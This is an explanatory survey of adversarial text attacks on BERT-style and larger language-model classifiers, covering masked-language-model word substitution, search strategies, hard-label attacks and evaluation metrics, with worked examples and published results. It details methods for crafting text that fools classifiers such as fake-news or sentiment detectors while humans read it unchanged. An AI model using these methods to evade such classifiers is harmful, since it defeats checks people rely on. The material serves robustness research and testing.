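# Adversarial text made with masked language models, inflection changes and character encodings

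## What adversarial text samples are and how they are measured

An adversarial text sample is a passage altered so that a text classifier mislabels it, although a human reader would still give it the same label. Researchers use these samples to test how robust classifiers are at tasks such as sorting news, flagging fake articles or judging the mood of a review. One common method replaces words with the predictions of a masked language model, which is trained to guess hidden words from the words on both sides. Another changes a word's grammatical form, such as "film" to "films", and a third changes the characters that encode the text while keeping its appearance nearly the same. Researchers were already fooling text classifiers in 2017 and 2018, for instance by flipping single characters. From 2019, many attacks targeted BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google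 presented in *BERT*. More recent work also targets newer models. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran their attack on six language models, including BERT, LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o.

In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) gave a BERT-based sentiment classifier the short film review "Perfect performance by the actor", and it returned "positive" with 99% confidence. When they replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", it returned "negative" with 100% confidence, though few readers would think the second reviewer liked the actor any less. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a smaller edit, in which changing "film" to "films" flips the predicted sentiment of advice to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack.

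### A definition with three conditions

The idea comes from image recognition, where two pictures can look identical to a person and still receive different predictions. Two different strings of text never look quite identical, so a definition for text has to set some limit on the change. Let $F$ be the target model (the classifier under test), $x$ a text that it classifies correctly, and $y$ the correct label. An altered text $x'$ is an adversarial sample if

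$$F(x') \neq F(x), \qquad \mathrm{Sim}(x, x') \geq \epsilon, \qquad H(x') = H(x) = y.$$

Here $\mathrm{Sim}$ is a numerical measure of similarity, $\epsilon$ is a threshold the tester picks, and $H$ is the label a human would assign. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) gives the first two conditions as a formula and states the condition on human labels in words. It also requires that the text read fluently. *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang et al., 2020) also requires that human predictions stay the same.

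The condition on human judgment is needed in addition to the similarity threshold because a small change can leave a text similar to the original but change its correct label. If the task is to tell modern from early modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer, as Morris and colleagues observe in their reevaluation. Jin and colleagues give an example from a task about whether one sentence follows from another. If the first sentence mentions a running kid in a red hat, it follows that a kid is running, but not that a girl is. A classifier that changes its output to match the new correct label has made no mistake.

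A program can check the first two conditions thousands of times during a search. People have to check the third, and they usually read only a small selection of texts afterwards. Jin and colleagues, for example, had judges read 100 altered texts per task. Published success counts are therefore based on the first two conditions.

### What a classifier receives and returns

BERT's input is a sequence of sub-word tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes how text is split into these tokens in two stages. The tokeniser first splits the text into words at spaces and punctuation. Within each word, it then finds the longest opening stretch of letters that is in the vocabulary, splits it off, and repeats this on the rest. "Johanson" may thus become "johan" and "son", with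 a marker on the second piece to show that it continues a word. If no entry matches at any step, the whole word becomes a single "unknown" token. A change that a reader barely notices can therefore give the model a quite different sequence.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) state in *BERT-ATTACK* that BERT uses byte-pair encoding, whereas Devlin and colleagues name WordPiece. The two methods are closely related. Byte-pair encoding builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces, while WordPiece, according to the history *Between words and characters* (2021), merges pairs that raise the likelihood a simple language model assigns to the data. Both methods split rare words into pieces, which attacks that substitute whole words have to handle.

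From the tokens BERT computes one vector per position. For classification, a special token stands at the front of every input, and its final vector $C$ serves as a summary of the text. One added layer with weights $W$ turns $C$ into a score $z_k$ for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$z = CW^{\top}, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The predicted label is the class with the highest $p_k$. With two classes, the label flips once the probability of the correct class drops below one half, so an attack does not need to push a review close to the opposite extreme.

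### How a masked language model learns to fill a gap

BERT learns general patterns of language before anyone trains it on labelled reviews. Devlin and colleagues took English Wikipedia (2,500 million words) and a corpus of books (800 million words), picked 15% of the tokens in each sequence at random, and trained the model to predict the original tokens. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. If "hairy" is picked in their example "my dog is hairy", the model usually receives "my dog is [MASK]", but occasionally "my dog is apple" or the original sentence. The random and unchanged tokens reduce the mismatch between this training and BERT's later use as a classifier, when its input contains no mask tokens.

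If $M$ is the set of picked positions, $t_i$ the original token at position $i$ and $\tilde{x}$ the corrupted sequence, training lowers the loss

$$L = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(t_i \mid \tilde{x}).$$

The masked model predicts the missing word from the words on both sides of the gap, since $\tilde{x}$ includes both, whereas a left-to-right language model such as GPT-2 uses only the earlier words. After training, the masked model assigns every vocabulary entry a probability at any position, and the most probable entries can serve as substitutes. However, training rewards only how well a word fits the context, and a word with the opposite meaning often fits just as well.

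### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues implemented 16 published attacks in the software framework *TextAttack* by dividing each into four parts, including a goal function, a transformation and constraints. The goal function defines success, which is any wrong label in an untargeted attack and one particular wrong label in a targeted attack. The transformation produces altered versions of a text, for example by replacing a word with a synonym, another inflection or a masked language model's prediction, or by replacing a character with a homoglyph, a lookalike with a different code. The constraints rule out versions that differ too much from the original, for instance by capping the number of changed words or requiring a replacement to be the same part of speech.

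The fourth part, the search method, determines which proposals to try and in what order. It can't try every combination, because a 20-word review with 50 candidates for each word has $51^{20}$ possible versions, roughly $10^{34}$. Greedy methods rank the words by their influence on the prediction and change them one at a time. Beam search keeps several promising versions at each step, and a genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the better ones.

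An attack's success rate depends on its constraints as well as its search method. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate than an earlier attack that used a genetic search, but the advantage came from looser constraints. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches under the same constraints, the genetic search did better.

### What the tester can see

With white-box access, the tester has the target model's parameters and can calculate which change would do the most damage. Black-box access gives only the model's outputs. Soft-label access includes the probability of every class, so a tester who sees the correct class fall from 99% to 80% knows the substitution helped and can build on it. Hard-label access gives only the most probable class, so the tester can't see that drop.

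*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) describes an attack that sees only the model's predicted label. The researchers believed they were the first to explore this hard-label case for text. Their program replaces up to 30% of the words with random synonyms until the label changes. It then restores original words wherever doing so keeps the label wrong, and finally runs a genetic algorithm to bring the text closer to the original. Later hard-label methods, including *HQA-Attack* (2024), kept the random start and refined the later steps.

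The best-known attacks of 2019 and 2020 assume soft-label access, which Guo and colleagues consider unrealistic for most commercial interfaces because these do not supply confidence scores. They also set a fixed limit on queries, or calls to the target model, since calls cost money and many near-identical inputs may expose the tester.

### The test sets

Four collections of labelled text turn up again and again in this literature:

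- Yelp: customer reviews of about 150 words, positive (ratings of 4 and 5) or negative (1 and 2).
- IMDB: film reviews of about 215 words, positive or negative.
- AG News: headlines with short descriptions, about 43 words together, on world affairs, sports, business, or science and technology.
- MNLI: sentence pairs from transcribed speech, fiction and government reports, where the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

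Testers rarely attack a whole test set. They usually draw 1,000 texts at random, though the samples differ. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested their method, CLARE, only on texts of at most 100 tokens, which excluded the longer Yelp reviews.

### The measures

The starting point is the target model's original accuracy $A_0$, the share of the $N$ test texts that it classifies correctly before any alteration. After-attack accuracy $A_1$ is the share it still classifies correctly once every successful alteration is in place:

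$$A_1 = \frac{\text{texts correct at first for which the attack found no adversarial sample}}{N}.$$

The attack success rate is the share of originally correct answers that the attack turned into errors:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0}.$$

Li and colleagues report in *BERT-ATTACK* that accuracy on Yelp fell from 95.6% to 5.1%. Of 1,000 reviews, the classifier got 956 right before the attack and 51 right after it, so the attack overturned 905, and its success rate is $905/956$, or 94.7%. Dividing by all 1,000 reviews would give 90.5%. Subtracting the final accuracy from 100% would give 94.9%, but that counts errors the classifier was already making as successes of the attack. A paper's wording is not always a reliable guide to the calculation used. Jin and colleagues describe their success rate as wrong predictions divided by all adversarial examples, but the 95.8% they report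 for one sentence-pair model, whose accuracy fell from 84.3% to 3.5%, agrees with dividing the drop in accuracy by the original accuracy.

How much of the text the attack had to change is a separate matter. For a text of $n$ words with $m$ changed, the modification rate is

$$\text{modification rate} = \frac{m}{n}.$$

"Spotless performance by the actor" has a rate of one in five, or 20%. Methods that also insert or merge words need a rule for counting changes. In the CLARE paper, an insertion counts as one change, and merging two words counts as one change if either word survives and as two otherwise.

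Cost is the mean number of queries per text. If the search for text $i$ takes $q_i$ calls to the target model,

$$\bar{q} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i.$$

The number of queries an attack needs grows with the length of the text. Jin and colleagues needed an average of 166 queries against BERT for film reviews of 20 words, and 1,134 for the much longer reviews on IMDB.

For fluency most papers use perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a language model finds a text. For tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$ it is

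$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely ones. Lower perplexity is taken as a sign of more fluent text. Perplexity also depends on the kind of text and on the model used to compute it, usually a small GPT-2. In the CLARE experiments, unaltered Yelp reviews have a perplexity of 51.5 and unaltered AG News items 62.8, so an altered text's perplexity is hard to interpret without the original's. Guo and colleagues make this comparison during their search, scoring each candidate by how far its perplexity exceeds the original text's.

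For sameness of meaning the usual proxy is a sentence-similarity score. An encoder $E$, most often Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, turns each text into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(x, x') = \frac{E(x) \cdot E(x')}{\lVert E(x) \rVert \, \lVert E(x') \rVert}.$$

Identical texts score 1. Jin and colleagues found the score less stable for texts of ten words or fewer. Neither this score nor perplexity is enough to determine what human readers would think, so *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) evaluates validity and naturalness by asking people about each separately.

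The same similarity score is often used both to constrain the search and to measure the result, and attacks set very different thresholds for it. In the versions that ship with *TextAttack*, BERT-ATTACK accepts any text with a cosine similarity above 0.2. The threshold for BAE, another attack that takes its substitutes from BERT, is 0.936, though it applies to a window of 15 words rather than the entire text. Success rates obtained under such different settings are little evidence of which method is stronger. Averages can also mislead. Li, Zhang and colleagues compute modification rate, perplexity and similarity over successful samples only, so an attack that fails on difficult texts may score better on these measures than one that succeeds on them.

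### TextFooler, the method to beat

TextFooler, an attack that Jin and colleagues published in 2019, is the baseline for nearly all later methods. It works with soft-label access, and its transformation uses a fixed space of word vectors in which synonyms are close together and antonyms are far apart.

The program first ranks the words by influence, deleting each one in turn and recording how the class probabilities change. It skips function words such as "the" and "when". Starting with the most influential remaining word, it looks up the 50 nearest neighbours in the vector space, keeps those whose cosine similarity to the original word exceeds 0.7 (0.5 in *TextAttack*'s version), and drops any with a different part of speech. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence, checks the sentence-similarity score against the threshold, and queries the target model. If any candidates flip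 the label, the program picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct class's probability the most and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if the program runs out of words.

This lowered BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing about 6% of the words. The main weakness is the choice of synonyms. Each word has a single vector, so its neighbours are the same whatever the word means in a given sentence. Jin and colleagues themselves list the result "One man testify the ransom money to the other", where the original had "shows". In their reevaluation, Morris and colleagues found "Great character interaction" changed to "Gargantuan character interaction", and "a grating, emaciated flick" to "a grates, lanky flick". The part-of-speech check catches some of these errors and the sentence-similarity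 check catches some others, but both run only after the candidates have been drawn from the vector space.

One remedy is a stricter filter. For their comparison with CLARE, Li and colleagues added a GPT-2 model to TextFooler to reject candidates that did not suit the sentence. The texts became more fluent, but the attack succeeded less than half as often on Yelp, because few of the synonyms both suited the sentence and fooled the classifier. BERT-ATTACK and CLARE instead take their candidates from a masked language model, which ranks them using the surrounding words.

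## Choosing which words to change

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) points out that a text of $n$ words with $K$ possible substitutes for each has $(K+1)^n - 1$ altered versions. Five words with three substitutes each give $4^5 - 1 = 1{,}023$ versions, few enough for a tester to run them all through the target model, but longer texts have too many to test exhaustively. Attacks therefore estimate which words the prediction depends on and use most of their queries on those words.

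### Scoring the words

The usual estimate hides one word at a time and records how far the output for the correct label falls. If $o_y(x)$ is that output for the original text and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$, the importance of the word is

$$I_i = o_y(x) - o_y(x_{\setminus i}).$$

Li and colleagues' *BERT-ATTACK* replaces the word with a mask token and compares the class's score before the softmax. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) deletes the word, as TextFooler does, and compares probabilities. Deletion, unlike masking, shortens the sentence and may make it ungrammatical, but the choice seems to matter little. Yoo and colleagues found that deletion works about as well as substituting the "unknown" token, which is similar to masking.

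Suppose a classifier gives "A warm and funny film" a 0.96 probability of being positive. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

| Hidden word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| warm | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| and | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| funny | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| film | 0.93 | 0.03 |

The ranking has cost six queries, one for the original sentence and one for each hidden word. "Funny" comes first, then "warm".

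### Greedy search

A greedy program works down this list and never reverses a change. It starts with "funny" and tries three substitutes, which in BERT-ATTACK and BAE come from a masked language model. "Amusing" gives the correct class a probability of 0.74, "comic" 0.58 and "witty" 0.83. None of them flips the label, so the program keeps "comic", which gives the lowest probability, and moves on to "warm". With "comic" in place, "tender" gives 0.57 and "gentle" gives 0.44. Because 0.44 is below one half, the classifier labels "A gentle and comic film" negative. The search took eleven queries, while an exhaustive search would have taken 1,023.

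BERT-ATTACK stops at the first substitute that flips the label. BAE follows TextFooler and picks the successful substitute that keeps the text most similar to the original. If the label still hasn't flipped, BERT-ATTACK stops after a set percentage of the highest-ranked words, whereas BAE continues until it has changed every word it can.

The importance score measures the effect of losing a word, not the effect of replacing it. If every available synonym of "funny" is just as cheerful, the queries used to test them achieve very little. An older attack called PWWS multiplies the drop from hiding a word by the largest gain from any substitute. This improves the ranking but can require more queries. In 8 of the 15 comparisons that Yoo and colleagues ran, PWWS needed more queries than a plain greedy search, which has no ranking and tests every substitute at every position before each change.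 The greedy search was also slightly more successful on average.

Testing every substitute for every word before each change takes many more queries as texts grow. For a 150-word review with 50 substitutes per word, the first round alone could take 7,500 queries, whereas ranking the words and trying all the substitutes for the top one takes about 200. The number of queries grows with the square of the text's length in the full search, but only in proportion to the length in the ranked search. Some attacks skip the separate ranking. CLARE compares positions and replacement words jointly, and MORPHEUS, which changes inflections, goes through the words one by one.

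### How much the ranking helps

Li and colleagues tested the ranking on MNLI, the sentence-pair task, by having BERT-ATTACK change words in three orders. After-attack accuracy was 7.9% when the program changed the most important words first, 20.2% in random order and 27.2% when it began with the least important. The share of changed words also rose, from 8.8% to 12.2% and 15.0%.

The ranking helps, though a random order does surprisingly well. BERT's original accuracy on this task was 85.1%, so changing words in random order overturned about 76% of its correct answers, compared with 91% for the ranked order.

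Yoo and colleagues ran a similar control and found that the benefit of ranking depended heavily on the source of substitutes. On Yelp reviews with substitutes from HowNet, a database of word meanings, ranking by deletion succeeded on 91.9% of texts and random order on 72.3%. With synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, the rates were 54.3% and 53.9%. Random order also saves the queries that ranking would use, which helps when the query budget is very small.

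### Keeping more than one text in play

Greedy search can fail because an early change that looked best rules out a better combination of changes. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the $b$ most promising texts after each round and extending all of them. With $b = 1$, it is the same as greedy search, and each additional text in the beam adds roughly as much computation as another greedy search.

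A genetic algorithm works with a larger population, 60 texts in the version that Yoo and colleagues tested. In each generation, the program picks pairs of parents, favouring texts that have already lowered the correct class's probability, and combines each pair into a child. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a common scheme in which each word of the child comes at random from one of the two parents. The program then replaces one randomly chosen word of the child with the best available substitute. The process repeats for up to 20 generations. Particle swarm optimisation also maintains a population, but combines each text with the best version of that text found so far and with the best in the whole population.

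Yoo and colleagues compared the searches using the same substitutes and constraints for each. The table gives their results against BERT with synonyms from word vectors, on Yelp and on a set of much shorter film reviews. Success rates are low throughout because the constraints were strict, with similarity thresholds of 0.9. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Search | Yelp: success | Yelp: queries | Short reviews: success | Short reviews: queries |
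|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% | 61 | 17.6% | 12 |
| Ranked by deletion | 33.7% | 189 | 17.0% | 29 |
| Plain greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 20.6% | 35 |
| Beam, $b = 8$ | 42.7% | 5,546 | 21.8% | 175 |
| Genetic | 37.6% | 5,098 | 21.8% | 516 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 21.8% | 2,413 |

On the short reviews, plain greedy search needs hardly more queries than ranked search, and searching beyond a beam of eight is not worthwhile. On Yelp, the last few points of success take many more queries. The genetic algorithm beats ranked search there, in line with the result of Morris and colleagues, but it needs 27 times as many queries, and beam search does better with about the same number. The genetic algorithm had a higher success rate than the beam of eight in only one of the 15 comparisons. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for a sentence or two and ranked greedy search for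 anything much longer.

### Simulated annealing

Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *BESA* (2021), start from a failure of ranked search. They found cases where changing the three top-ranked words together did not fool the classifier, but changing only the first and third did. A program that works strictly down the list misses this combination because it changes the second word before it reaches the third.

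BESA first finds the best substitute for every word by querying the target model with each candidate that passes its filters. It ranks the words by the drop these substitutes cause, so its importance score measures real replacements. It then looks for a combination that makes the following quantity small:

$$y = P_{\text{true}} + 0.01 \times (\text{number of changed words}),$$

where $P_{\text{true}}$ is the probability of the correct label. The program repeatedly picks a word, puts in its substitute and recalculates $y$. If $y$ falls, it keeps the change. If $y$ rises to $y_{\text{new}}$, it still keeps the change with probability

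$$p = e^{-(y_{\text{new}} - y)/T}.$$

$T$ is the "temperature", a term taken from the slow cooling of metals. In ordinary simulated annealing, the search often accepts worse candidates when the temperature is high and rarely does so when it is low.

With the published settings, however, BESA never becomes selective about which changes it accepts. It runs 20 trials at each of three temperatures, 1,000, 500 and about 167, and then stops. Since $y$ can rise by only about 1 in a single step, even the worst change has a 99% chance of acceptance at the lowest temperature. The choice of words does vary. The program tries the top-ranked word first, then draws at random from ranks 2 to 5, and finally from ranks 3 to 9. It can therefore change the first and third words without changing the second, and this variation may account for much of the benefit that Yang and colleagues attribute to annealing.

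Against BERT, BESA succeeded on 99.8% of IMDB reviews while replacing 2.7% of the words. TextFooler succeeded on 93.9% with 10.1% of the words replaced, and BERT-ATTACK on 84.7% with 7.8%. On the short film reviews, BESA succeeded 97.9% of the time, compared with 92.4% for particle swarm and 83.2% for BAE. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the search method, because Yang and colleagues ran each rival with its own recommended settings. For example, BESA's filter accepts a sentence similarity of 0.5, while BAE's recommended minimum is 0.8. The looser filter can't fully explain BESA's higher success rate, since BERT-ATTACK's filter in *TextAttack* is looser still and BERT-ATTACK succeeded less often.

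Yang and colleagues report running time instead of queries. BESA took 56,251 seconds, nearly 16 hours, to attack the IMDB sample, while TextFooler took about 5 hours and BAE about 2. Particle swarm was far slower and processed only 73 IMDB reviews in a week. BESA probably makes most of its queries in the first stage, because the annealing tries at most 60 changes. If 20 candidates per word passed the filters, a 236-word review would need 4,720 queries before the annealing began.

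### When only the label is visible

All these searches depend on measuring how much the probability of the correct class falls. With hard-label access, the tester can't see that hiding "funny" in the example lowers this probability from 0.96 to 0.62, because the answer is "positive" both times. All five words score zero, and the program can't detect that "comic" lowered the probability more than "witty" did.

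Most hard-label methods therefore begin, like the attack by Maheshwary and colleagues, with random replacements that flip the label, and repair the text afterwards. *HQA-Attack* notes that earlier methods use many queries during this repair and can get stuck in a local optimum, where no small change improves the text although a better version exists. Guo and colleagues blame greedy repair, which settles one position at a time and does not return to it.

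Their method, LBA, keeps all the initially changed positions open. At each step it picks one at random and proposes another synonym. Before spending a query, it scores the proposal as the product of a quality term, based on similarity and fluency, and an estimate of the position's importance:

$$A_j = \frac{e^{f(j)}}{\sum_t e^{f(t)}},$$

where $f(j)$ counts how often changes at position $j$ have appeared in label-flipping texts so far. LBA compares this score with that of the current text and uses a partly random rule to accept or reject the proposal. Only accepted proposals go to the target model. Adding the importance term raised the share of these that flipped the label from 21.8% to 28.8% on short film reviews, so the program does learn something about the words from labels alone.

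On Yelp, with a limit of 200 queries, LBA and the other hard-label attacks fooled BERT on 97% of texts. TextFooler, which could see the probabilities, fooled it on only 32%, probably because ranking the words of a 152-word review uses up many of the queries. The hard-label attacks have identical success rates because they share the same random start, but they differ in how much they repair the text afterwards. LBA's finished texts had 8.2% of their words changed, compared with 17.2% for the next best attack. Larger models were harder to fool. With the same query limit, the attacks succeeded on 63% of Yelp reviews against LLaMA 2 and 51% against a model listed as GPT-4o, though its version name indicates a "mini" model. Against the GPT model, LBA had to change 22% of the words.

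Several groups have looked for better starting points. *Efficient hard-label adversarial attacks against natural language processing models*, a Chinese-language paper, uses an attention mechanism to build the first altered text and then searches clusters of synonyms. *Hard label adversarial attack with high query efficiency against NLP models* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025) also aims to save queries. In *LimeAttack*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues rank the words by fitting a simple, explainable model to the target's behaviour around the original text, and then apply beam search.

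Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, object that such rankings score each word in isolation. They look for a small group of words $S$ that holds the prediction in place. The program keeps those words, randomly hides others, and estimates how often the label survives:

$$p_S = P\big(f(z) = f(x)\big),$$

where $f$ returns the predicted label and $z$ is a randomly masked copy of $x$ that retains $S$. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", "great" alone does not hold the label reliably enough, but "great" and "character" together do. The program adds one word at a time and, to save queries, concentrates its samples on the groups that are hardest to tell apart. It then replaces the words in the chosen group with near neighbours from a vector space.

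With 100 queries, PivotAttack succeeded on 47.5% of short film reviews against BERT, 6 points above the next best method, but on only 9.7% of Yelp reviews. These rates are far below Guo and colleagues' 97%, in large part because Liang and colleagues allowed half as many queries and discarded any text with too many changed words, a limit absent from LBA's formulation. As with BERT-ATTACK, choosing the words well helps less than one might expect. Against an LSTM, an older neural network, replacing the chosen words with a random group lowered success on short reviews from 50.6% to 46%. The target's training made a larger difference. PivotAttack fooled a small Qwen2.5 model on 93.5% of Yahoo questions when the model had no training for the task, and on 46.2% after fine-tuning.

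Each method searches the possible altered texts differently, so each fails on different original texts. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) therefore runs three attacks in sequence, restarting from the original text whenever one fails. The seven available attacks allow 210 such sequences. Chen and colleagues use an evolutionary search to find one that succeeds often and changes few words, testing candidates on 100 film reviews against their own copy of BERT. They then use the same sequence against other models and report that it beats both single attacks and hand-picked combinations. The order matters because the three attacks share one query limit, so any queries the first uses without success leave fewer for the others.

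## Replacing words with a masked language model's predictions

In the worked example above, the program already had "amusing", "comic" and "witty" to try in place of "funny". In BERT-ATTACK, Li and colleagues get such words from a copy of BERT not trained as a classifier. The target model in their main experiments is a separate BERT, fine-tuned for the task.

### From the original text to the altered one

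The program splits the text into $n$ sub-word tokens $h_1, \dots, h_n$ and runs them through BERT once, with no token masked. At each position $j$, it keeps as candidates the $K$ vocabulary entries $v$ that BERT rates most probable:

$$C_j = \underset{v}{\operatorname{top-}K}\; p_j(v \mid h_1, \dots, h_n).$$

One pass therefore yields $K$ candidates for every position in the text. $K$ was 48 on every dataset, according to correspondence with one of the authors quoted in the code of TextAttack's version.

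For each word in the importance ranking, the program removes function words such as "the" from the candidates, along with antonyms in sentiment tasks. It tries the rest in the greedy search described above, and gives up once it has changed a set share of the words, 40% for most datasets. The authors consider this limit unimportant because most texts need only a few changes, and the limit just saves queries on the hardest ones.

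Suppose BERT's candidates for replacing "funny" in "A warm and funny film" are "funny", "amusing", "the", "sad", "comic" and "witty". The program discards "funny" because it is the original word, and its filters remove "the" and "sad". It tries the other three, keeps "comic" and moves on to "warm", as in the earlier example.

BERT has run only once, however, on the original sentence, so its candidates for "warm" suit a sentence containing "funny". The program doesn't check how well they go with "comic". This matters little when an attack changes one word in 25, as BERT-ATTACK does on long reviews. But in news items it changes about one word in six or seven, and two substitutes that each suited the original text may not suit each other.

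### Hiding the word or leaving it visible

Li and colleagues leave a word visible when they use BERT to find substitutes for it, even though BERT learnt to predict masked words. They explain why with the sentence "I like the cat". If the program masks "cat", nothing in the rest of the sentence suggests a cat, and "dog" is just as fluent. Leaving "cat" visible lets BERT use it, so the predictions should stay closer to the original meaning.

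BERT's training prepares it to predict words that aren't masked, because some of the tokens it had to predict were left unchanged in its input. Leaving the text unmasked also takes less computation, since one pass through BERT covers every word to be replaced, whereas masking would require a separate pass for each.

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined how much difference this makes. They took AG News items that TextFooler had already altered and, for each word it had changed, collected 30 candidates from each of three sources: BERT with the word hidden, BERT with the word visible, and TextFooler's word vectors. They then sorted the candidates with WordNet. The table gives the average number of each kind among the 30.

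| Kind of candidate | Word hidden | Word visible | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Synonym in another sense | 0.36 | 0.58 | 1.01 |
| Antonym | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Other form of the same word | 0.57 | 1.19 | 1.55 |
| Anything else | 28.93 | 27.99 | 27.22 |

BAE masks the word it replaces, while Li and colleagues state that BERT-ATTACK does not. Chiang and Lee have this reversed, attributing the hidden-word method to BERT-ATTACK and the visible-word method to BAE.

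Leaving the word visible nearly doubles the number of true synonyms, though they still make up far less than one in 30 candidates. The number of antonyms also rises, since a word's opposite is closely related to it. In the news headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight", BERT's suggestions for "Private" include "google", "ukrainian" and "baltimore" when the word is hidden, and "personal", "independent" and also "public" when it is visible. About a third of the visible-word candidates are function words such as "from" and "by", which BERT-ATTACK's filter would remove.

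These counts probably make the replacements look worse than they are, because a word can suit a sentence without being a WordNet synonym of the original. In one film review used by Li and colleagues, the program changed "story" to "plot", which few readers would object to, whether or not a dictionary lists the words as synonyms. Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate the candidates under "anything else". But they show that using a dictionary does not guarantee good substitutes either. PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet, replaced 26,600 words in their sample, and 75% of the replacements belonged to a different sense of the word. For example, it changed "Around the world" to "Around the cosmos".

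### Words that BERT splits into pieces

BERT's predictions are single vocabulary entries, so they can't directly replace a word that BERT splits into several. If the word has $t$ pieces, the program has $K$ candidates for each piece and combines them in every possible way, which gives

$$\underbrace{K \times K \times \dots \times K}_{t} = K^t$$

combinations. For "Johanson", which may become "johan" and "son", it would pair every candidate for "johan" with every candidate for "son". It joins the pieces back into words, has BERT compute the perplexity of each combination, and keeps the $K$ combinations with the lowest perplexity. They then go through the filter and on to the target model like any other candidates.

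With $K = 48$ candidates per piece, a word split into two pieces has 2,304 combinations and a word split into three has 110,592. The claim that BERT-ATTACK runs its language model only once is therefore true only of whole words. Li and colleagues nevertheless found that this step added little time. The attack took 16.0 seconds per IMDB review with it and 14.2 without it, compared with 42.4 for TextFooler. But TextAttack's documentation warns that its version of the attack is "super slow" and advises users to reduce the number of candidates. A likely reason is that a word in $t$ pieces has $K^t$ combinations, so a single long, rare word can have more combinations than the rest of the text has candidates.

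To find out what the step contributes, Li and colleagues reran the attack but skipped every word that BERT splits. Accuracy on Yelp after the attack was 7.1%, compared with 5.1% for the full method. The attack changed 4.3% of words instead of 4.1%, and sentence similarity was 0.74 instead of 0.77. The effect was somewhat larger on MNLI, where accuracy was 14.7% instead of 11.9% and the attack changed 9.3% of words instead of 7.9%. Most common words are whole entries in BERT's vocabulary, so a long review usually contains enough of them for the attack to replace, while a single sentence leaves the program fewer alternatives.

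### Results against fine-tuned BERT

Li and colleagues attacked a BERT model fine-tuned for each task, using the same 1,000 randomly selected test texts per task as Jin and colleagues. In MNLI, they altered either the first or the second sentence of each pair. The fake-news articles average 885 words, far more than the texts in the other tasks.

| Test set | Accuracy before | BERT-ATTACK: accuracy after | Words changed | Queries | TextFooler: accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
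|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 90.9% | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 95.6% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 |
| AG News | 94.2% | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 97.8% | 15.5% | 1.1% | 1,558 | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| MNLI, first sentence | 85.1% | 11.9% | 7.9% | 44 | 25.3% | 26.5% | 152 |
| MNLI, second sentence | 85.1% | 7.9% | 8.8% | 19 | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

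BERT-ATTACK overturned only slightly more of the correct answers on IMDB than TextFooler did (87.5% against 85.0%), but it changed fewer words and needed less than half as many queries. It altered about 9 words in an average review, while TextFooler altered about 13. BERT-ATTACK probably used nearly half of its 454 queries to rank the roughly 215 words in a review.

The program had to replace a far smaller share of the words in reviews than in news items. In AG News, it had to replace six or seven of the 43 words. Li and colleagues infer that the classifier relies on only a few words to classify a long review, which isn't how people read one.

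TextFooler did better than BERT-ATTACK in one case, on the second sentences in SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs. These sentences average only eight words. TextFooler reduced accuracy to 4.0%, compared with 7.4% for BERT-ATTACK, but it changed more words. A very short sentence gives BERT little context for its predictions, and Li and colleagues suggest adding ordinary synonym replacement in such cases.

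The attack also works against models other than BERT. It reduced an LSTM's accuracy on Yelp from 96.0% to 1.1%. The accuracy of a larger version of BERT fell from 97.9% to 8.2% on the same reviews.

BERT-ATTACK's results are not strictly comparable with TextFooler's, because the two methods apply their similarity thresholds differently. TextFooler checks similarity during the search. According to the correspondence in TextAttack, BERT-ATTACK first generated all the altered texts and then discarded those with low scores. Its threshold was between 0.4 and 0.7 for datasets such as IMDB and between 0 and 0.2 for datasets such as MNLI. A stricter threshold would have left more texts unchanged and lowered the success rates. TextAttack's developers settled on 0.2 for every dataset, because a tester cannot derive the right value from the training data.

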